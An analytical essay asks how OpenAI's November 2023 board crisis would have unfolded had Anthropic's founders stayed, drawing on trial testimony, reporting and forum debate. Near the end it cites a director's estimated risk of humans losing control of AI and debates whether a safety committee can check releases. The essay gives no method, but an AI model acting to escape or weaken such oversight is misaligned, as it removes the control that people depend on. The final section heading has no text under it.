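# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis if Anthropic's founders had never left

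## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who had already left

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The five-day crisis began on Friday 17 November 2023, when the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

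About three years before the crisis, a group of senior people left OpenAI to start a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, led the group, which included his sister Daniela. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board and gave up his seat because of the marriage. Several of the directors who later fired Altman shared the group's worry about the dangers of powerful AI, so this report asks how the crisis would have gone if none of these people had left. Nobody can test an answer, so any argument for one has to start from what did happen.

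### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that equals or beats people at most kinds of work), benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and still put the mission first. So they created a company under the charity, which OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and everything above it belonged to the charity. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

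OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could hire and fire its chief executive. Investors signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns, even if they lost their entire investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

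The purpose of a nonprofit board came up in court in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took it to trial. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's directors choose the chief executive, judge the work, and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, but do not run the organization day to day. The former director Tasha McCauley told the same jury that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), though the design relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

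By 2023 the company had two layers. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal analysis, describes a partnership, reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, in which employees and outside investors held their interests. The partnership was the majority owner of a second company, and Microsoft was the minority owner. Microsoft had invested a total of $13 billion in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in the last round. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft got in return a licence to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits, and a say in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its work.

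Microsoft did not get a seat on the board. Investors in a young company usually do, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* points out, but OpenAI's directors represented "humanity" instead. The directors also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and under the early agreements Microsoft had no rights to anything OpenAI developed after that point. Billions of dollars from OpenAI's largest investor therefore depended on the judgement of people it could neither appoint nor remove. Confino (2023) made a similar point in Fortune during the crisis.

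OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. Under the structure it announced in October 2025, described in *Our structure*, the charity is now the OpenAI Foundation. It still appoints the company's directors but owns about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft.

### The directors and the vote

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI, Brockman as president and chairman of the board and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who were not OpenAI employees and had no disqualifying interest in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had resigned earlier in the year and had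 not been replaced.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove a colleague without warning or a formal meeting, so long as they agreed in writing. The board had six members, so four votes were enough. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted 4–0 to remove Altman, with Altman and Brockman taking no part. The four had concluded that they could not trust what Altman told them. Altman denies trying to deceive anyone.

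### The five days

Around noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. The board announced the decision shortly afterwards, writing that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one, and the directors said they expected "a seamless transition".

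The board had also decided that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reported that the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor left the same day.

On Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return, under pressure from Microsoft and other investors. The press reported that day that the board had agreed in principle to resign and then let a deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator, but the talks failed. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, wanted Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They had also approached other candidates, including Dario Amodei, who declined.

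During that short exile, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The jury saw the exchange in 2026, and it later became a joke on the internet.

The contest shifted on Monday 20 November, when Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, with Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry among its members. Microsoft also signalled that any OpenAI employee could have a job there. In a letter released the same day, OpenAI staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. In the end 745 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, a board member who had joined Friday's 4–0 vote to fire Altman. He also publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

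Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" on Altman's return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. Sutskever joined the directors' vote to reinstate him. Asked at the trial about his change of mind, Sutskever said the instability had threatened to destroy OpenAI and called the vote "a Hail Mary".

### The terms of the return

Under the agreement, Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Of the four directors who had voted for the firing, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

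Altman had to make concessions in the settlement, though. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and he had to accept an investigation into the events. On 29 November, OpenAI formally reinstated him, Murati became chief technology officer again, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board (Fortune, 2023). In a message to staff that OpenAI published that day, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry had also come back.

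Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and Altman rejoined the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Campbell had left unhappy, and Musk's side called her as a witness, but the directors' backgrounds had clearly changed. A think-tank researcher on AI policy and a chief scientist had left the board, and a software executive and an economist had joined.

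### The people who had left for Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. He had worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of research jointly with Sutskever, who would later vote to fire Altman. OpenAI wrote that "a handful" of colleagues were leaving too, to start a project that would probably do more research and less product development. Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to years of collaboration. In the same post, OpenAI promoted Murati to senior vice president for research, product and partnerships. Murati, whom the board would put in charge in 2023, therefore owed part of her position to the reshuffle that followed Amodei's exit.

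The founders came from several parts of the organisation. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark policy director. Chris Olah had led research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who had been working with OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish, an OpenAI researcher, had led the work on "scaling laws", which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. These six and Dario Amodei are the seven former OpenAI leaders whom the Associated Press counts in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Some lists include an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, another author of the GPT-3 paper, who left in the same weeks and also has that title.

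Others, including Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, followed them to Anthropic over the next two months. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), resigned in January 2021 and set up a research nonprofit instead. He is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

The group had much of OpenAI's knowledge of how to build large language models, and it included some of the company's most senior people on safety and policy. An anecdote from the trial gives some idea of Dario Amodei's place among the staff. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he had challenged Musk's plan to race towards AGI at a meeting in February 2018, and that Musk had called him a "jackass". At the next meeting, Amodei gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam holds more than $50 million of OpenAI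 stock, so he had reason to make Musk look bad but little reason to flatter Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

The list of directors that OpenAI published in March 2019 includes Karnofsky but none of Anthropic's founders. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy at the time, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. Of the people discussed here, only he gave up a vote on the nonprofit board when he left.

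### The lawsuit

Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts. In the suit, he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding them. He asked for Altman's removal from the leadership and around $150 billion in damages. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit, and that he was trying to hobble a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

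The firing was a side issue in a case about money and promises. Musk's lawyers raised it because they wanted the jury to doubt Altman's honesty, and the directors who had fired him were the obvious witnesses. Lawyers had questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. He testified again at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, where the jury also heard from Altman, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, the last two by recorded video.

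Almost all of them had a personal interest in how the events were described. Altman and Brockman were defending themselves, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI could be worth more than $30 billion if the company goes public, according to a figure Musk's lawyer put to him. Nadella was speaking for Microsoft, a co-defendant. Toner and McCauley were explaining a decision that led to the loss of their board seats. Sutskever and Murati had each founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI for researchers. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified about OpenAI's early years, is the mother of four of Musk's children.

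Testimony like this is most useful where people with opposed interests agree. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* quotes Altman conceding "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" under cross-examination on 12 May, which fits the former directors' accounts. The directors blamed lying for the breakdown, but Altman said it came from misunderstandings and a difference of opinion.

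The verdict does not settle which of them was right, because the jurors answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time and never reached his accusations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

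Anthropic's founders do not appear in the witness list for the trial's first two weeks in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, or in KTVU's daily log of the final week. The jury heard about them from other people.

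## What would have had to be different for the founders to stay

The course of the November 2023 crisis would have depended a good deal on why Dario Amodei stayed. If Altman had somehow won back Amodei's trust, Altman would have had a loyal head of research during the crisis. If Altman had kept Amodei by giving him control of research, Altman would have been running a smaller part of the company. If the directors had kept Amodei by dismissing Altman in 2020, they could not have fired Altman in 2023.

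The founders did not testify at the trial, so the evidence about their reasons for leaving comes from journalists, Sutskever's deposition, and interviews Amodei has given as the head of a competitor.

### How to test a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if the past had been different. Nobody can test such a claim by experiment, so historians and political scientists have tried to work out what separates a careful counterfactual from idle speculation. In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals, two of which matter most for OpenAI. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, by the philosopher Virmajoki (2020), examines the six in turn.

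Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a counterfactual should change as few established facts as possible, which excludes giving Napoleon missiles. Cotenability means that the imagined change and the reasoning built on it can both be true. The standard example is Robert Fogel's claim that without railroads the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. One supporting argument was that somebody would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early ought to predict railroads as well.

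Arguments about Anthropic's founders can fail by assuming they stayed while relying on the reason they left. For example, the claim that Amodei would have warned the board about Altman had he stayed relies on his distrust of Altman, which by his own account is why he left. Anyone who makes this claim has to explain why he would have stayed despite that distrust.

Virmajoki also asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. The answer depends on why there was none. If he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have had bread. This does not worry him much, because one can imagine the oatmeal gone and the rest of the kitchen unchanged. Amodei, however, would have had to agree to stay at OpenAI, and any arrangement he agreed to would have changed the company in other ways.

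The political scientist Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, argues that the best counterfactuals make fairly short-term predictions and allow for people whose actions push history back towards its original course. He also warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", chosen because they support a view the writer already holds. By Levy's standard, the three years from December 2020 to November 2023 are a long time, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and received most of Microsoft's $13 billion investment.

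### Three years of quarrels

Most of the detail about the break comes from two long articles published in the spring of 2026. Keach Hagey's article for the Wall Street Journal, republished by To Vima, draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main passages in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary mostly hostile to Altman. The notes give one side of a dispute, though Amodei took them before he had a rival company to promote.

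The trouble began before Altman ran OpenAI. In 2017 Musk, then its main funder, had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. Executives abandoned the plan after several employees talked of resigning. Brockman says he was not serious about it.

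After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed this pact to the New Yorker. Brockman called it informal, and Altman disputed the suggestion that he had traded it for the title of chief executive.

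The Microsoft deal of 2019 caused a worse breach. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter at the top. The clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman accepted the demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

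Some of the quarrel was about status. In 2018 Dario Amodei was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. Daniela Amodei was co-leading the work on language models, and she and Dario refused to let Brockman join it. She offered to step down rather than give way, and Altman reluctantly kept Brockman off the project. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make Dario vice president of research, and wrote to the board that Dario would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

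The truce lasted a few months. Altman then summoned the Amodeis and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Daniela fetched the executive Altman had named as his source, who said she knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. Hagey and the New Yorker give nearly the same account, but they may have relied on the same sources. Altman told the New Yorker that he remembered it differently and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

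In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another. Brockman wrote that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and Altman, who had seen the review in advance, called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point. By then the founders were at odds with Brockman at least as much as with Altman, so reconciling Altman and Amodei would not have been enough to keep them.

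### What Amodei asked for

According to Hagey, Altman went to Amodei's house towards the end of 2020 to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Sutskever described the conditions a little differently in his deposition of October 2025. In one of the memos he wrote for the directors in 2023, he had complained that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about this, Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions. He said he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright.

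Sutskever had an interest in the matter, because he and Amodei led research together and he would have lost his half if Amodei had run all of it. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he made the complaint in a memo meant to get Altman dismissed, and he did not need to invent unreasonable demands by Amodei to do that. The two accounts are also broadly consistent. In both, Brockman has to leave or at least step aside, and Amodei gets more power over research but does not ask for Altman's job.

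In November 2023, the New York Times reported that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and that they gave up and left when they failed. The Times cited three people familiar with the attempt, in a passage that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The newspaper dated the departure to 2021, although OpenAI had announced it in December 2020.

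Hagey does not report any such attempt. The Times's sources may have meant the complaints to the board that Altman suspected the Amodeis of encouraging, which they denied. The sources may also have meant the demand to report directly to the board, which would have taken research out of Altman's hands and which an ally of his could easily have called a coup. Or the founders may simply have asked the directors to dismiss him. The Times had three sources, so some appeal to the board probably took place, but its exact aim is uncertain.

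### The reasons Amodei has given

According to OpenAI, when it told its staff in December 2020 that Amodei was leaving, he thanked Altman and said that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. He was still tactful in September 2023, two months before the crisis, when he told Fortune (2023) that a group inside OpenAI had believed, more strongly than most of their colleagues, that models would keep improving with more computing power and that the models also needed safety work. He said the members of the group trusted one another.

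Dario Amodei has since become blunter about why the group left. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he said it was false that they had left over the Microsoft deal. He also denied that they had objected to selling products, since they had built GPT-3 themselves. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things, and he had come to think it "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". In 2025 he told an audience that the group had not felt OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* quotes him saying it is futile to work for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview,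 he asked why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) reported.

Anthropic benefits from this story. In the "Gods and Demons" chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao writes that the company embraced its reputation as the principled lab next to a reckless OpenAI. Hagey reports that Anthropic's staff call this positioning the "healthy alternative". She also gives rivalry over power and credit a larger part in the break than Amodei does.

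Still, Amodei did not make up the distrust afterwards. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote in the papers that the New Yorker obtained. Hao reports that he saw Altman's secrecy over the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a danger to humanity. Her book says the Amodeis used the words "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" to people around them, according to *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). His distrust also explains how Amodei can deny leaving over the Microsoft deal when his list of demands shows how much he cared about its terms. By his account, the worst part was that Altman misled him about them.

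Amodei also disagreed with OpenAI's strategy. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo that distinguished "market companies", which do good by selling products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company, and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

Better pay or a higher title would therefore have done little to keep him. He wanted a position where he did not have to rely on Altman's word, and reporting to the board would have given him one.

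### Unchanged terms

The founders might have stayed in any of three ways, each of which people at OpenAI had at least considered at the time. In the simplest, they keep their old jobs under Altman, with Brockman still at the company. This seems to require the smallest change to events, because only a dozen or so people have to decide differently.

It is also the hardest to reconcile with what those people said. Amodei had told Altman that he would accept nothing less than reporting to the board, which rules out the old arrangement. Something would have had to weaken either his distrust or his ability to leave. Investors might have turned him down, or the colleagues he trusted might have declined to come. Such accidents could have kept him at OpenAI for a year, but probably not for three. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research connected with effective altruism (a movement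 that tries to do the most good with its money and regards AI as a grave risk) rose above $100 million a year in both 2021 and 2022, more than twice the earlier average. A discontented group of famous safety-minded researchers would have found it easier each year to leave. Levy says a counterfactual should allow for this kind of return to the original course.

What the founders could have told the directors in 2023 also depends on why they stayed. They would have had little to tell if they had made peace with Altman, and though they might have had a lot to tell if they were stuck, they would also have been the people most likely to leave before then.

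The scenario in which the founders stay on unchanged terms is still useful for isolating the effect of their presence, because it keeps everyone in the same job. It is better for measuring that effect than for guessing what would have happened. Virmajoki argues that even a far-fetched change to history can show what caused an event.

### Early removal

In this scenario, the directors side with the founders and dismiss Altman in 2020 or 2021. That would have required a majority of the nonprofit board to turn against him, and Sutskever's testimony suggests this was a long way off. He said that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one only after several directors left in quick succession. None of those departures had happened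 when the founders left.

In principle, the 2018 pact offered a shorter route to removing Altman. Brockman told the New Yorker that Altman had volunteered to resign if Brockman and Sutskever ever both wanted it, so they could have asked him to. But this would have benefited Dario Amodei, who wanted Brockman fired and Sutskever's share of research for himself, and Altman could have refused because the pact wasn't binding. Mowshowitz puts little value on informal agreements of this kind.

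Early removal is therefore the least likely of the three. It would also have happened at a much smaller company, before ChatGPT and when Microsoft had made only its first investment. OpenAI might still have had a crisis in November 2023, but the board could not have fired Altman as chief executive then unless he had come back in the meantime.

### Amodei's terms

In the remaining version, Altman agrees that Amodei will run all research and report to the board, and that Brockman will leave OpenAI or at least have nothing more to do with Amodei's work. This is the most likely way for the founders to have stayed, because it mainly requires changing one decision by Altman, and if Sutskever is right, Altman had not made up his mind. Altman also tended to give way when he might lose Amodei. He made his 2018 promise, kept Brockman off the language models, accepted the demand about the merger clause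 and agreed to the promotion.

Whether Altman would have kept the agreement is more doubtful. Tetlock and Belkin say a counterfactual should have implications testable against real events, and the obvious test here is how Altman's earlier concessions to Amodei turned out. His 2018 promise to Amodei conflicted with another promise, and Microsoft got its power to block mergers. A direct line to the board would have protected Amodei better than a promise, but the directors would have had to defend that arrangement whenever Altman tried to take back control of research.

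Other people would have had to accept the conditions too. Brockman was a co-founder and Altman's closest ally, and Altman would have had to sacrifice him to keep a man who distrusted them both. Sutskever thought the conditions unfair in retrospect, and he might have resigned. If he had, the board would have lost the chief scientist whose memos and vote made Altman's 2023 firing possible.

If everyone had accepted the terms and the agreement had held, Altman would have run OpenAI's products and finances in 2023, and Amodei would have run development of the models those products depended on. Only the directors would have been above both men. Murati might not have been the obvious interim chief executive, because she would not have had the promotion that followed Amodei's exit. Brockman would not have been there to resign on the first evening of the crisis.

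The products might also have come out on a different schedule. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to start a race. He had worked on commercial models at OpenAI and says he never opposed them, so he would not necessarily have stopped ChatGPT. But a head of research who wanted three quarters of the company's effort to go to the public good could well have delayed it. Without ChatGPT's success in the winter of 2022–23, OpenAI would have had fewer employees and less valuable shares, and Microsoft would have had less reason to invest another $10 billion.

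The founders are hard to insert into the five days of November 2023 because the concessions that would have kept them at OpenAI would also have changed the directors' reasons for acting and Altman's means of fighting back. Altman and Amodei would still have disagreed about how fast to go and how much to sell, and each could have taken the disagreement straight to the board. The directors might well have had to choose between them before November 2023, with Brockman already gone.

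## Three views of how the crisis would have gone

Commentators have argued since 2023 about whether OpenAI's directors could have won, but hardly anyone has asked how the November 2023 crisis would have gone if Anthropic's founders had still been at the company. Three answers are worth considering: the quarrel over Altman would have ended before November 2023, his firing would have held, or he would have returned anyway. Each is at least partly reconstructed from what people wrote about related questions. Most of those people had no inside knowledge, and many were active in effective altruism, the movement commentators linked to Toner and McCauley.

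### No crisis in November 2023

Nobody has published this view in full. The case for it begins with two similar complaints. By 2020 Dario Amodei had decided he could not rely on what Altman told him, and in 2023 four directors decided the same. Had Amodei stayed, he would not have waited three years to raise his complaint. Removing Altman early would have settled it outright. Alternatively, if the board had accepted Amodei's terms and given him a direct line to it, he would have brought each dispute to the directors while it was still small, and they could have ruled on it without dismissing anyone.

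The timing also helps, because before ChatGPT and most of Microsoft's investment, the staff had less to lose from a change of leader and Microsoft had less reason to offer them all jobs.

Without Anthropic, the quarrel just before the firing might not have happened either. In the autumn of 2023 Altman tried to get Toner off the board over an academic paper she had co-written. According to the New York Times, he complained that it criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised Anthropic's. The paper could not have praised Anthropic if the company had not existed. But it may have been a pretext, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in a comment that Willison quoted on 22 November 2023. Gwern wrote that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint directors who agreed with him and so control the board for good. If that was the aim, Altman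 would have found another pretext.

The closest published argument to this view concerns the three directors who had resigned earlier in 2023: Zilis, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd. In *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, which Salter (2023) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Linch thought it more likely than not that at least one of them would have opposed removing Toner, and that the more politically skilled might have found a compromise short of firing Altman. Linch admitted that this was hard to verify. The same reasoning applies to the founders, since a company with more experienced people near the top has more chances to settle a quarrel quietly.

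However, the founders had spent about three years quarrelling within management and had settled very little. Relations have not improved since. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and "gaslighting", as Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. OpenAI had just announced a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic failed to reach one, so commercial rivalry accounts for some of the anger. But Hao's book shows that the complaint of gaslighting was not new. It is hard to picture the two men sharing a company peacefully until the end of 2023. More plausibly, the fight would have come sooner, at a smaller company.

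### The firing holds

Several people have published parts of the argument that the firing would have held. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The four directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they had no explanation that the staff believed and nobody suitable to run the company, since even Murati wanted Altman back.
2. The founders' departure had removed people who could have helped. Daniela Amodei, Clark and Olah could have told the staff why the directors no longer trusted Altman. Karnofsky could have told the other directors much earlier.
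3. Dario Amodei would have been a ready successor, but by the time the directors approached him he was running a competitor.
4. With all of them still at OpenAI, the directors could have named a chief executive whom the researchers already worked for. Enough of the staff would have stayed, Microsoft would still have had a working OpenAI to deal with, and Altman could no longer have threatened to take the whole company with him.

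Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in Salter's thread, came close to this view in December 2023 when he listed what the directors might have done differently. They could have asked Altman for more power early on, hired advisers who understood corporate politics, and planned for a fight. They could also have made it OpenAI's policy to let past and present employees criticise the company, so that the public would have known why people had left for Anthropic. Dai did not discuss what would have happened if those people had stayed, but most of his suggestions would have been easier to carry out with allies in senior management.

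Other commenters blamed the directors' lack of unity. In *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a forum discussion of the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, one commenter wrote that the board's resolve would have been much stronger if Sutskever had not endorsed Altman's return.

The result looked open at the time. A commenter in another forum discussion, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, noted that bettors on the prediction site Manifold put Altman's chance of returning at 50% and his chance of starting another AI company at 38%. They were betting play money and knew little beyond what newspapers had reported. Still, if the odds were anywhere close to even, a trusted successor could have changed the result.

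For a day or so the firing held. On Monday 20 November, Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman now worked for Microsoft. The directors had kept Altman out, but that same day more than 500 employees were threatening to follow him, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. An argument that the firing would have succeeded therefore has to show both that Altman would have stayed away and that OpenAI would have survived without him.

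In his 2024 essay *Is OpenAI OK?*, Gwern attributes OpenAI's success around 2020 to the "taste" of a few people who bet on scaling before its richer rivals did. He names Kaplan, Dario Amodei, Christiano, Sutskever and Alec Radford, and says that most of that group has since left. If he is right, a board with Anthropic's founders on its side would have had some of the people responsible for OpenAI's success. However, Gwern also dates the start of OpenAI's possible decline to the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, some 20 months after the founders left. The staff of 2023 had built their best model without the founders and had good reason to think they could build the next one too.

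### Was losing Karnofsky's seat a mistake?

Forum writers have argued more about Karnofsky's seat than about any other effect of the split. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the board as part of the deal. One commenter in a later debate over the grant thought that losing the seat had destroyed the value of the whole deal, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought Altman's camp to keep it. The commenter wrote that about half the board was sympathetic to AI safety at the start of 2023, and that nobody on it was a year later. The commenter conceded that the effort might have failed anyway if Altman could take the whole company elsewhere.

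The most direct reply is that the safety faction did not lose a vote when Karnofsky left. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in Salter's thread that he was reasonably confident Toner had replaced Karnofsky. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, voted to fire Altman. Anyone who thinks Karnofsky's departure mattered therefore has to explain what he would have done differently from Toner.

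Open Philanthropy also had no permanent claim to the seat. Its grant ran for three years, and Karnofsky has said the foundation wanted the seat for a few years to help with governance early on. Gwern wrote that nobody cared or noticed when the arrangement lapsed, and that he had to contact the foundation to confirm that it had. After the lapse, who held the seat depended on whom the other directors would accept.

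People also disagreed about how much a single vote could have mattered. Ryan Carey, another participant, said that Altman never gave the directors worried about AI anything close to a majority, and that they got one only because two or three others left and Sutskever changed sides. Gwern replied that they had often been near a majority and may have had one at the end of 2020, depending on how one counts Sutskever and Hoffman. He conceded that his list for the end of 2021 must be wrong, because it had more names than he believed the bylaws allowed. If Gwern was right about 2020, Karnofsky's vote could have mattered just as the founders were deciding to leave. But both counts assume that a director who feared AI would also have voted against Altman. Sutskever feared AI and was still loyal to Altman for years.

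Critics of the grant took the failed firing as proof that the board seat had brought little influence. One defender answered that bettors had thought Altman might well not return, and that if he hadn't, nobody would call the influence small.

The argument resumed in 2026, when Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), which was mainly about people losing control of AI, he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. One commenter asked whether the committee would be a real check. Another pointed to OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, under which the committee can halt a model's release. Others objected that a company can ignore its own rules, and that most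 of the danger comes from training and internal use before any release. Toner's experience is a reason to take the doubters seriously. She cast a decisive vote to remove Altman, and he was back within five days.

### Altman returns anyway

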